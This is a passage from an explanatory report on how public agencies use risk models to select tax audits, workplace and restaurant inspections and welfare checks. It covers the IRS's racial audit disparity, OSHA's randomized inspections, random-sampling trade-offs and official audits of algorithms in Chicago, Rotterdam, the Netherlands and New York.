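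### Two targets for American tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses a much larger random sample, auditing about 15,000 tax returns almost line by line each year. It samples some groups of taxpayers more heavily than others and weights the results to represent the whole country. Henderson and colleagues add that the IRS trains one of its main risk scores, the Discriminant Function, on these audits rather than on targeted ones. The selection loop therefore cannot distort that score in the usual way.

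Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, combined nearly 72,000 of these random audits with data on 148 million returns and 780,000 ordinary audits. They estimated that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS doesn't record race, so they inferred it from names and neighbourhoods. They estimated the gap with two methods, one that should understate it and one that should overstate it, and checked this against data on North Carolina voters who had reported their race.

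Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers based on their earnings and children. On the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00 percent of Black claimants and 1.04 percent of other claimants. An automated system that did not use race selected most of the returns it audited. The IRS audited Black claimants more often than others who had underpaid by similar amounts, so the amount of unpaid tax did not explain the gap.

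Elzayn and colleagues then asked what would happen if the IRS used a different target to choose the same number of EITC claimants for audit. The IRS's main program for selecting these claimants targets overclaimed credits, such as an EITC payment for a child who doesn't live with the taxpayer. The alternative target was total unpaid tax, whatever the cause. Because the random audits had checked every part of each return, the team could apply both targets to the same people. It ranked the returns once by a model's predictions and once by what the audits had found, as a perfect model would.

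| Basis for choosing EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average unpaid tax per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | Not comparable |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Actual total unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

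Changing the target from overclaimed credits to total unpaid tax reverses the racial disparity in audits. The largest amounts of unpaid tax come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), and they are disproportionately not Black. Mistakes about children are more common on Black claimants' returns, perhaps partly because the rules fit unmarried couples badly. An overclaim can't exceed the maximum credit, which was $6,143 in 2014, but the unpaid tax on hidden income has no such limit.

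The table also shows the effect of the choice of target separately from the effect of prediction errors. A model that predicted overclaimed credits perfectly would still select Black claimants about 1.1 percentage points more often than others, so better predictions would remove only part of the actual 2-point gap. That part may come from uneven data. For example, birth records are more likely to lack the father's name for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

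Random audits can't determine which target the IRS should use. Officials might reasonably want to protect a welfare programme from wrongful claims, and the government has singled out these credits as prone to improper payments. But if the public goal is to collect the tax people owe, overclaimed credits are a poor proxy.

Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Switching the target to total unpaid tax would raise these claimants' share of audits from 3 to 93 percent and the average cost of an audit from about $33 to $345. At the predicted averages, the extra $312 would find another $4,200 in unpaid tax, so the switch would easily pay for itself if the IRS had the money. On a fixed budget, however, the IRS could do only about a tenth as many audits. For the price of one audit that finds $10,000, it could do ten cheaper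 ones that together find about $51,000 in overclaimed credits. With fewer audits, the IRS could choose the most promising cases and would find more than $10,000 per audit on average, but it is doubtful that it would find five times as much.

The cheap audits may look better than they are. The IRS conducts most of them by post and usually disallows a claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply, even though silence doesn't prove the claim was wrong. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply, according to Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias*. The article adds that the agency plans new audits partly from past results. The IRS may therefore select more returns from people who tend not to answer letters, which would create a feedback loop by treating non-replies as evidence of wrong claims.

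### What the IRS has changed

The IRS commissioner acknowledged the racial disparity in May 2023. Kiplinger's *IRS Promises Fewer Audits of Earned Income Tax Credit Claims* reports that the agency promised fewer postal audits for four credits, including the EITC, and pilots of new ways to select EITC returns. A later review by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), confirms that the number of EITC audits fell but finds that the IRS still had to define its process for reducing the disparity. The review also reports that the agency was testing two new selection models it had developed but had no results yet.

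Fewer EITC audits mean fewer audits of Black taxpayers, but they don't correct how the IRS selects among claimants. If the IRS halved every claimant's chance of an audit, the rate would fall from 3.00 to 1.50 percent for Black claimants and from 1.04 to 0.52 percent for others, so the Black rate would still be 2.9 times as high. The new models could change that ratio, depending on their target. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had also recommended that the IRS review its selection algorithms more systematically and write guidance on using research about fairness. In January 2025, the IRS expected the guidance to take another year.

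### Where injuries happen and where a visit prevents them

Both tax targets measure what is wrong with a return, not what an audit would change. The difference can matter a great deal for an inspection programme that exists to prevent harm. Suppose a foundry will have 40 injuries over five years without a visit and 38 with one, while a warehouse will have 20 without and 16 with. Visiting the warehouse would prevent twice as many injuries, even though the foundry is twice as dangerous.

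Let Y₀ be the number of injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, Y₁ the number it would have with one, and X the facts on file. A ranking by predicted risk uses the expected value

E[Y₀ | X],

whereas a ranking by preventable harm uses

E[Y₀ − Y₁ | X].

Nobody can observe both Y₀ and Y₁ for the same workplace. But if an agency chooses workplaces to inspect at random, the inspected and uninspected workplaces with the same X are alike on average, so the difference in their later injuries estimates the effect of a visit. Without random selection, comparing inspected workplaces with others is misleading because inspectors usually choose the more dangerous ones. Comparing each workplace with its own past is also misleading, since one picked after an unusually bad year will probably improve anyway.

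The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners can visit less than 1 percent of about 8 million workplaces a year, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). From 1999 to 2014, OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme listed workplaces with high injury rates, which Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* puts at two to four times the national average. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) explains that OSHA assigned inspections at random because it had too few inspectors to cover the whole list.

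In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9 percent. This implies about 27 serious injuries per workplace over that period without an inspection. They also used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections under other targeting rules.

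| Rule for choosing workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with OSHA's programme |
|---|---|
| OSHA's rule: high past injury rates, then a random draw | 1 |
| Most injuries expected in future | Nearly 2 times, at most |
| Most injuries that a visit would prevent | 2 times, at most |

*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, published in The Regulatory Review, uses past data to put the largest possible gain at 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade, worth nearly $1 billion. OSHA has not tested either rule in a new trial, and estimates of what the best rule could have achieved tend to shrink in practice.

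The small difference between the two alternative rules is encouraging for agencies without data from randomly chosen inspections. If a visit prevents about 9 percent of injuries everywhere, the workplaces with the most expected injuries are also those where a visit prevents the most. OSHA's larger problem was relying on past injury rates. Some of the gain may also come from choosing larger workplaces. A workshop with 20 employees and two injuries a year has a higher rate than a warehouse with 1,000 employees and 50 injuries, but a 9 percent reduction prevents far more injuries at the warehouse.

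Predicted risk might be a much worse guide in fire inspection, where inspectors can't reduce some of the dangers. An agency can find out how much this matters only by measuring the effect of visits in different groups, preferably by choosing at random which properties to visit.

We also learn little from OSHA's draw about workplaces that never made the list. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that ranking by injury rate sends inspectors to many firms that comply with the rules and misses dangerous firms that underreport their injuries. An inspection can also raise a workplace's recorded injury rate, because employers tend to keep fuller injury logs afterwards. An earlier study in California, where a 1993 mandate required the state to conduct some inspections at random, avoided that problem by measuring injuries through workers' compensation claims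 and other independent records. ISHN's *Workplace safety inspections save lives, don't destroy jobs* reports that injury rates fell by 9.4 percent, close to the national estimate, and injury costs fell by 26 percent.

### What a random share costs

An agency that reserves some visits for random picks gives up some of the findings it would have made by following its model. Suppose the invented town, using the model trained on any violation, first draws some restaurants at random from the whole list and then chooses the rest of its 200 visits by score.

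| Random visits out of 200 | Violations found, on average | Margin of error for the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | No estimate |
| 20 | 112 | ±18 percentage points |
| 40 | 104 | ±12 |
| 100 | 80 | ±8 |

When a tenth of the visits are reserved for random selection, inspectors find eight fewer violations, or 7 percent of the total. They find just as many warm fridges, because these turn up as often in random visits as in the others. Inspectors would find fewer warm fridges if the random visits replaced some of those chosen by a model trained on warm fridges, which are a better target. Using that model, they find 30 in 200 visits. If 20 of the visits were random, they would find 28, and eight more people would fall ill.

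One year of 20 random visits gives a very poor estimate of a base rate of 20 percent, with a margin of error of 18 points. Pooling five years of visits would narrow the margin to about 8 points if conditions stayed the same. Alternatively, because inspectors already see nearly every old building, the town could make all 20 random visits in newer ones and weight the results from each group by its number of buildings. This would narrow the margin to about 10 points, but inspectors would miss two more violations.

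### Combining selection with estimation

Henderson and colleagues developed this idea into Adaptive Bin Sampling, a method for the IRS. A model predicts the unpaid tax on every return, and the method groups returns with similar predictions into bins. It then draws bins at random, giving those with higher predictions a better chance, and picks a random return from each bin drawn. A setting controls how strongly the draw favours the high bins. Every return has a known chance of selection, so analysts can weight each result by the inverse of that chance, as in the correction for the urn model.

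Suppose an office has 100 returns, 20 with high predictions and 80 with low ones, and can audit ten. It audits eight of the high group, finding $1,000 each, and two of the low group, finding $100 each. Every high return had a chance of 8/20, or 0.4, and every low return a chance of 2/80, or 0.025. The estimated total is

8,000/0.4 + 200/0.025 = 20,000 + 8,000 = $28,000,

or $280 per return. The plain average of the ten audits is $820, nearly three times as much. The weakness of the method is that each low return stands for 40 others. If one of the two had owed $1,000 instead of $100, the estimated total would have jumped to $64,000.

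The team tested the method on random IRS audits from 2006 to 2014, treating them as the whole population and using each method to select 600 returns a year. For every method, the team selected the first two years' returns at random.

| Way of choosing returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimated average | Spread of the estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
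| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, steadier setting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Bin sampling found about 5 percent less unpaid tax than choosing only the highest predictions, a difference within the uncertainty of the test. It almost eliminated the bias, but its estimates varied much more from run to run. An agency that needs a precise figure every year would want a larger random sample or a setting that favours the high bins less.

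Choosing only the returns with the highest predictions did surprisingly well at finding unpaid tax. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the model's errors and yearly changes in the returns varied its choices enough for it to keep learning. They warn that this might not hold with a larger population and budget. The result also depends on random audits for the first two years, which an agency starting from its own old inspections wouldn't have.

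### Objections from agencies

Inspection managers object that a random visit wastes time they could spend on a dangerous site. The objection is strongest when the model is good and the harm severe. Even then, agencies can often choose sites at random without diverting many visits from more dangerous ones. OSHA could not visit every workplace on its list, so a lottery among them took no inspector away from a site that clearly deserved the visit more. A city could do the same among restaurants with nearly equal scores. It could then measure what visits achieve at those restaurants, but not what the model misses among the low-ranked ones.

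Random checks also burden people who have done nothing wrong. In the IRS test, more than half of the random audits found less than $200. An audit can freeze a poor family's refund for months, and Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that auditing people who complied can make them less compliant later. The IRS's random audits are also unusually demanding because they examine the whole return. But targeted selection burdens innocent people too, and it may choose them from the same groups year after year, while a lottery spreads the burden evenly.

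Random inspections don't have to affect many people, because a sample's precision depends mainly on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population. The IRS, for example, needs to audit only about one return in 10,000 at random. A city whose inspectors make 200 visits a year would have to use a much larger share of them, which helps explain why cities seldom keep random samples. Neighbouring cities that use the same inspection form could share the work by pooling their results.

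The Dutch government told parliament that DUO had used only random checks since it stopped risk-based checks in June 2023. At a misuse rate of 3.8 percent, DUO would have to check about 26 students to find one case, compared with about three under the old procedure. Random selection no longer singles out any group, but DUO investigates about 25 students who are entitled to their grant for every one it catches misusing it.

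## What official audits examined and found

A fixed inspection schedule can partly substitute for a random sample, because inspectors visit even the places with the lowest risk scores. Chicago's health department was supposed to inspect high-risk food premises, such as restaurants, at least twice a year; medium-risk ones, such as grocery stores, once a year; and low-risk ones, such as bars, once every two years. If inspectors keep to this schedule, the model changes only the order of their visits, which is why Kannan and colleagues thought a feedback loop unlikely. In 2016 the city's inspector general checked whether the visits had taken place.

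### Chicago's missed inspections

The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General is an independent body that investigates waste and mismanagement in most parts of the city government. Its *Audit of Chicago Department of Public Health Food Establishment Inspections* (2016) examined whether the department had carried out routine inspections as often as the rules required, followed up on complaints and known violations promptly, and reported the results accurately on the city's public data site.

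Most of the figures are for 2015, the model's first year of use. The office's announcement, *OIG Finds Only 43.9% of Restaurants and Similar Establishments Received All Required...*, gives the number and share of premises that received the minimum. The totals below are calculated from those two figures.

| Risk class | Required minimum | Premises, approximately | Received the minimum | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
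| High | Two visits in 2015 | 8,120 | 3,566 (43.9%) | 4,560 |
| Medium | One visit in 2015 | 3,090 | 2,478 (80.1%) | 620 |
| Low | One visit in 2014 or 2015 | 4,350 | 1,078 (24.8%) | 3,270 |

This shortfall was much older than the model, so the model can't have caused it. The department could not say when, if ever, it had last met the standards. Illinois could have withheld grant money, which came to $2.5 million in 2015, but every year the state agency meant to enforce the schedule approved a "corrective action plan" in which the city proposed far fewer inspections. The auditors estimated that the department needed at least 56 more inspectors.

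The auditors' other two answers were favourable. The department had followed up complaints and violations promptly, and the inspection results on the public site were complete and accurate. The accuracy of those results supports the university re-analyses of Chicago's model, which used the city's published data. But accurate copies of the inspectors' reports still reflect differences in how strict the inspectors were.

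None of the three questions concerned the risk model, and neither the summary nor the announcement mentions it. The auditors used as their standard the legal schedule, which follows US Food and Drug Administration recommendations. They did not set out to determine whether a critical violation was a good target, or whether a second yearly visit prevents any illness.

### Whether a loop could have formed

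The audit refutes the claim that every restaurant received its required inspections, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that no feedback loop can form. A restaurant visited once instead of twice still has a label for that year, and the model estimates violations per visit. The missing visit makes the estimate less precise but does not by itself bias it.

Of every 100 high-risk premises, 44 received both visits. The published percentages don't show how many of the other 56 received one visit and how many received none, so anywhere from 44 to all 100 may have produced a label. In the other two classes, premises that fell short had no routine visit at all, so about 3,900 premises, a quarter of the city's total, produced no routine label for at least a year. Complaint inspections don't fill this gap because the city left them out of the training data. However, the city said it used the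 model to prioritize among its highest-risk establishments, so the ranking probably contributed little to the gaps in the lower classes.

A loop also requires someone to retrain the model on results that the model influenced. Kannan and colleagues examined a version fitted to inspections from before May 2014, and the department began using the model in January 2015. That version therefore can't contain such a loop, although its labels were selective if staff had skipped some premises in earlier years. A loop could have begun only when the city trained a version on inspections from 2015 or later.

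A researcher could test the remaining possibility by using the published code to produce approximate scores and comparing them with the public inspection dates. If the high-risk restaurants with no visit in 2015 mostly had low scores, the department was in effect using the ranking to ration inspections, and a retrained model would have lacked labels for those restaurants. If the unvisited restaurants were spread evenly over the scores, they were skipped for some other reason. Without that comparison, the full-coverage defence is weaker than it first appeared but still possible.

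In June 2017 the auditors asked the department what it had done since the audit. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Follow-Up Report on CDPH Food Establishment Inspection Audit* concludes that the department had begun corrective action but that a full solution depended on the state. DNAinfo's *After restaurant inspections fall short city hire 23 more investigators* (2017) reported a plan to hire 23 people. CBS News described them as 20 inspectors and three supervisors. The department had 38 inspectors at the time, and the auditors had called for 56 more, which would make 94. Hiring 20 would bring the number to 58, about 62 percent of that total.

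The rest of the solution was to revise the rules on inspection frequency, which the state expected to do in 2019. CBS News inferred that some premises, particularly low-risk ones, would get fewer inspections. Requiring fewer inspections raises the compliance rate without any extra visits. If the state had required only one visit a year to high-risk premises, every restaurant visited once in 2015 would have counted as compliant.

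Fewer visits might still be the right policy. The auditors recommended a schedule that was both affordable and "effective in promoting food safety", which is the closest they came to addressing the public goal. To follow that recommendation, the department would need to know how much illness a visit prevents, and it can't learn that from the inspection records or the model's scores.

### Rotterdam's Court of Audit

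A Dutch municipal court of audit examines whether a city's policies are effective, efficient and lawful, and reports to the city council. In April 2021, Rotterdam's court of audit published *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), an exploratory study of the ethical use of algorithms, with the welfare model as a case study.

According to Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city had no complete list of its algorithms and nobody with final responsibility for them. It also had no guidelines for evaluating them and did not check whether they performed better than older methods. For the welfare model, the auditors could not trace how staff had made ethical choices, and recipients could not find out what part the algorithm had played in their invitation to an interview. The auditors also warned that using low literacy, a stand-in for origin, could bias the results. The city accepted all six of their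 recommendations.

Of the court's findings, the lack of a comparison with older methods is the most relevant to the public goal. The city's internal evaluation had compared the model with random selection, which was probably not the procedure it replaced. But in its summary, the court does not question the label, which combined honest mistakes with fraud.

The trade union federation FNV and a civil rights group, Platform Burgerrechten, raised that question within days, in a letter to the council on April 19. They argued that risk profiling in social security repeatedly finds mostly mistakes, not fraud, and that the city should help people with their paperwork instead (FNV and Platform Burgerrechten, 2021). They also rejected the city's argument that scoring spares other recipients an interview, saying that this does not repair the biased treatment of one group.

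The two groups also criticised the auditors for using guidelines that mainly tested data accuracy and neglected fundamental rights. This criticism is too harsh, since the court's summary is largely about transparency and fairness. The groups also wrote in their letter that the auditors had found no documentation of how the algorithm worked. Journalists later obtained the code, a handbook and internal evaluations, so either the auditors were looking for a different kind of document or the city had not given them everything.

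Rotterdam described the findings more mildly than the auditors had. In a later answer to members of the Dutch parliament, published by the Tweede Kamer, the city maintained that it already critically checked whether its variables were useful and non-discriminatory, but acknowledged that it should record those checks better. Better records could address only part of the auditors' criticism, because they had also warned that measures against bias were insufficient. Rotterdam eventually stopped using the model, though accounts differ on how much the audit contributed.

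### New rules after the audit

Rotterdam then hired consultants to design a system of oversight. Their report, *Governance voor de verantwoorde toepassing van hoog-risico-algoritmen in de gemeente Rotterdam* (Wierenga, Verbeek and Al-Saqaff, 2021), proposes three criteria for identifying high-risk applications, which would then need an impact assessment. An application is high-risk if the algorithm cannot be explained fully and briefly to an average resident, if the city acts on its output without a human assessment, or if its use could conceivably lead the city to treat someone unjustly. It also counts as high-risk if staff are in doubt about any of these. The welfare model would have met the first criterion because its 500 trees could not be explained fully and briefly.

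The design nearly distinguishes a target from a public goal. It divides every application into data, algorithm, result and impact, and defines impact as the public value the city hopes to create. For example, better decisions about felling trees are a result, and more pleasant public space is the impact. But the screening question about impact covers only injustice, not whether the result produces the intended value. The screening has no question about data because a separate privacy assessment covers that. Such an assessment can establish whether the city may use a record, but it is poorly suited to checking whether the record measures the right thing.

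In spring 2024 the court published *kleur bekennen* (roughly, "showing one's colours"), a follow-up the council had requested. The auditors found improvements and were much less critical than in 2021. They also identified more than 60 algorithms that might be risky, according to Gemeente.nu, while the city's register listed only 20 in mid-September. The court's director, Marjolein van Asselt, called internal oversight weak and said it was unclear how officials arrived at their risk assessments.

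She objected mainly that officials, rather than elected politicians, were deciding which risks were acceptable. Gemeente Rotterdam responded with *Rotterdams politiek-bestuurlijk waardenkader algoritmes 2025* (2025). From a national code with 30 values, such as privacy, non-discrimination and efficiency, the city selected those that deserve special attention. It declined to rank them, arguing that their importance depends on the case. For a system that warns people about noise in the old harbour, the city puts personal autonomy first. For crowd control at large events, it puts safety and efficiency first and accepts that some people will have to take a detour.

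The list only partly meets the objection. It tells officials what to consider, but the auditors had also wanted politicians to decide how to weigh performance against risk. Senior managers and members of the city's executive, who are politicians, still make that decision case by case. According to the same document, council members asked why the city should use algorithms at all. They were told that the reasons were effectiveness and efficiency, and that the purpose of each application would be recorded.

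*Rotterdams Algoritmekader 2025-2028* (Versteeg, 2025), a further framework from October 2025, deals more directly with the gap the auditors found in 2021. Staff must now specify what performance an application should reach and by when, and consider alternatives, including using no algorithm.

How much this helps depends on the measure they choose. If the city had required the welfare model to achieve a hit rate of at least 30 percent, meaning the share of selected people who had an unlawful benefit, the model might have narrowly passed with its estimated 31.5 percent. That rate counts a ten-euro mistake the same as deliberate fraud. A requirement to reduce how long people are overpaid would have exposed the problem, because the yes-or-no labels didn't include durations.

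### Advice on random samples

The advice on Rotterdam from El Aazani and colleagues was not an official audit. Algorithm Audit, the foundation that later studied the Dutch student-grant profile, brought together five people from universities, ombudsman's offices and a city government for one meeting in June 2023.

Of the reviews of Rotterdam's model, the one by El Aazani and colleagues dealt most directly with feedback. They warn that a city relying on one selection method can investigate some groups too often while others escape investigation. They recommend drawing random samples, changing profiles regularly, and using expert-written profiles alongside the algorithm. They consider continuous random sampling especially important because the city can use the results to monitor the other methods for bias.

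Rotterdam already had a random sample but mixed its results into the training data. The commission proposes also using those results as a check. Changing the profiles spreads the burden of investigation but can still leave some people with no chance of selection, whereas a random draw from all recipients gives everyone a chance.

The sample would have to be fairly large to reveal bias against small groups. At Rotterdam's base rate of 21 percent, 300 random interviews a year would give a citywide margin of error of about 5 percentage points. A group that made up a tenth of recipients would contribute about 30 interviews, with a margin of about 15 points. Pooling five years of results would narrow this to between 6 and 7 points if the group's true rate stayed the same.

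The commission deliberately left out data quality and the division of responsibilities, arguing that existing frameworks already gave enough concrete guidance on both. It did note that Rotterdam's training data were unrepresentative. Its view of the frameworks seems too optimistic for labels, judging by how auditors had applied one of them the year before.

### Nine algorithms of the Dutch government

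In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit developed a framework of basic requirements for algorithms, which it then applied to nine algorithms. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, published in May 2022, reports that three of the nine met all the requirements.

According to the full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), the auditors scored each algorithm on governance, the model and its data, privacy, and the management of computer systems, with ethical questions in all four areas. They chose algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and seemed likely to have problems. They therefore warn against generalizing from these algorithms to the whole government, so six out of nine should not be read as a government-wide failure rate.

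| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to number plates | Met the requirements |
| Driver testing office | Helps assess medical fitness to drive | Met the requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments that may be unlawful | Met the requirements |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Screens applications for pandemic support | Weak computer controls |
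| Benefits department of the tax administration | Helps decide on housing benefit | Weak computer controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension applications | Weak computer controls |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Failed on several counts; no check for bias |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreigners | Failed on several counts; unclear agreements with its supplier |
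| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several counts; could not verify the results itself |

The police system is the one most like the risk scores in this field. It directs attention to places that already have recorded incidents, so it could be subject to the same feedback as the urn model. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that the police did not check the system for bias. In a later news release, it called the reactions of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed at odds with the intentions of the state secretary for digitisation, who had promised to tackle the shortcomings.

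The auditors studied the pandemic support scheme in more detail. Its risk model compared what a business had stated with government records, such as tax returns. The agency approved low-risk applications automatically and paid within five days. Officials examined high-risk applications by hand, as well as every later application from a business that had misused the scheme.

This is a sensible way to pay thousands of businesses quickly, but it can produce selective labels. If the agency never later checks a sample of the automatic approvals, it won't record the errors among them. Businesses with a past finding can keep getting new ones because an official always checks them.

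The court's conclusions concern agreements with suppliers, access to data, bias, and supervision of independent agencies. The auditors found that some organisations had never properly agreed on what their algorithm should be able to do, which at least bears on its purpose. But passing the audit did not mean that an algorithm served its public goal. The Benefits Intelligence Agency could control access to its files perfectly and still send municipalities alerts that led mostly to trivial corrections.

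Auditors also warned that shutting down an algorithm is not automatically safe. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. Amsterdam faced a similar trade-off when it ended its welfare pilot.

### New York's fire inspection software

In 2025 the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected auditor, reviewed the fire department's inspection software, FIRES, in the *Audit Report on the Development and Implementation of the New York City...*. FIRES handles scheduling, inspection records, fees and violations for the Bureau of Fire Prevention, whose roughly 400 inspectors carry out more than 250,000 inspections a year. It is separate from ALARM, the department's risk model, which ranks buildings for fire companies to inspect between emergencies.

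The auditors asked whether FIRES met the goals in its specifications and was reliable and secure. They read contracts, tested functions, accompanied inspectors and surveyed users. They found that the department had paid its main contractor about $18.4 million without getting all the automatic scheduling it had ordered. Supervisors still corrected proposed lists by hand, some units did not use the scheduling tool, and the system cancelled an inspection if a supervisor took no action for 45 days. In May 2024, 49,834 inspections were overdue, about a fifth of a year's work.

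The scheduling tool proposes inspections that recur every one, two or five years. The report does not mention the risk ranking, so it does not assess whether ALARM predicts the right thing or whether fire companies follow it. It also counts all overdue inspections equally, although missing some may be far more dangerous than missing others.

The auditors recommended that every unit use automated scheduling, partly because manual scheduling makes it easier to favour particular owners. City investigators were reportedly looking into whether people had paid for faster inspections. The department disagreed with the recommendation, saying that supervisors must be able to respond to immediate dangers and that the system reschedules cancelled recurring inspections.

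Boston's pilot suggests that discretion can weaken a good ranking, but a list based on due dates contains little information about danger, so a supervisor might well improve on it. The department could allow exceptions and require a written reason for each, which would also leave evidence for a corruption inquiry.

### Why purpose is harder to audit

More recent Dutch audits have also concentrated on internal rules. In October 2023, a month before Amsterdam ended its welfare pilot, the city's College van B&W replied to a draft report by the Amsterdam court of audit on the city's control framework for algorithms (*Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023).

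Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Onderzoeksplan algoritmes* (2025), the research plan of the city's court of audit, lists effectiveness, fairness, transparency and security among the conditions that algorithms should meet. The main conclusion nine months later was narrower and concerned compliance. *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'* (2025) reports that staff did not always follow the city's rules, which made it unclear whether they were doing enough to reduce the risks.

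An auditor needs a standard to compare an agency with. Chicago's auditors could count visits in the agency's records and compare them with the standard of two a year. No comparable rule states how closely a model's target must track its public goal, and the data needed to measure that relationship are often missing, which is why the agency chose a proxy. Managers can also act on a finding about procedure, for example by hiring inspectors or completing a register. An auditor who rejects a target has to suggest what the model should predict instead, and may be told that this is a political decision.

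Still, auditors could more often examine whether a model serves its purpose. The courts of audit and Chicago's inspector general all have mandates to review effectiveness, and they can usually demand records that an agency withholds from outsiders. An auditor with access to Rotterdam's labels could have calculated error rates for each group, which journalists could not do. By reading 200 randomly chosen cases with a finding, the auditor could also have estimated what share were small or honest mistakes, to within about 7 percentage points.

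New York's comptroller did something similar on a smaller scale when auditors checked whether building inspectors had made a required return visit to ten vacated properties. The check also showed that the department often did not know whether the danger had gone. Auditors could routinely examine whether targets serve their purpose by requiring each agency to state its target, its public goal and its evidence that the two are related. They could then report missing evidence as they would any other gap in an agency's records.

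### Legal duties and the new European dates

Rotterdam had assured its council that algorithms did not make decisions directly. FNV and Platform Burgerrechten replied that this was no concession, because European data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions. El Aazani and colleagues add that Dutch cities must be able to explain their decisions, which was one reason they recommended simpler models. They knew of no court ruling on whether a complex model can meet that legal duty.

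Rotterdam had also used SyRI, a national system that combined government records to flag possible benefit fraud, in two neighbourhoods. In 2019 a majority of the council was willing to continue, but the mayor stopped the project because of doubts about its legality. A court in The Hague ruled against SyRI the following year. According to the two groups' letter, the judgment requires that people be able to contest how an algorithm has assessed them.

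The EU's AI Act will add duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits or to reduce or reclaim them. A score for restaurants would probably fall outside this category. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as decisions on benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Versteeg's framework gives an earlier date, August 2, 2027, for the whole Act to apply.

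Two of these duties concern targets and feedback. Article 10 of the Act requires developers to set out their assumptions about what the training data are supposed to measure. Article 15 requires them to limit feedback loops in systems that continue to learn while in use. It is less clear whether Article 15 covers a model like Rotterdam's, which staff rebuilt once a year but which did not learn while in use.
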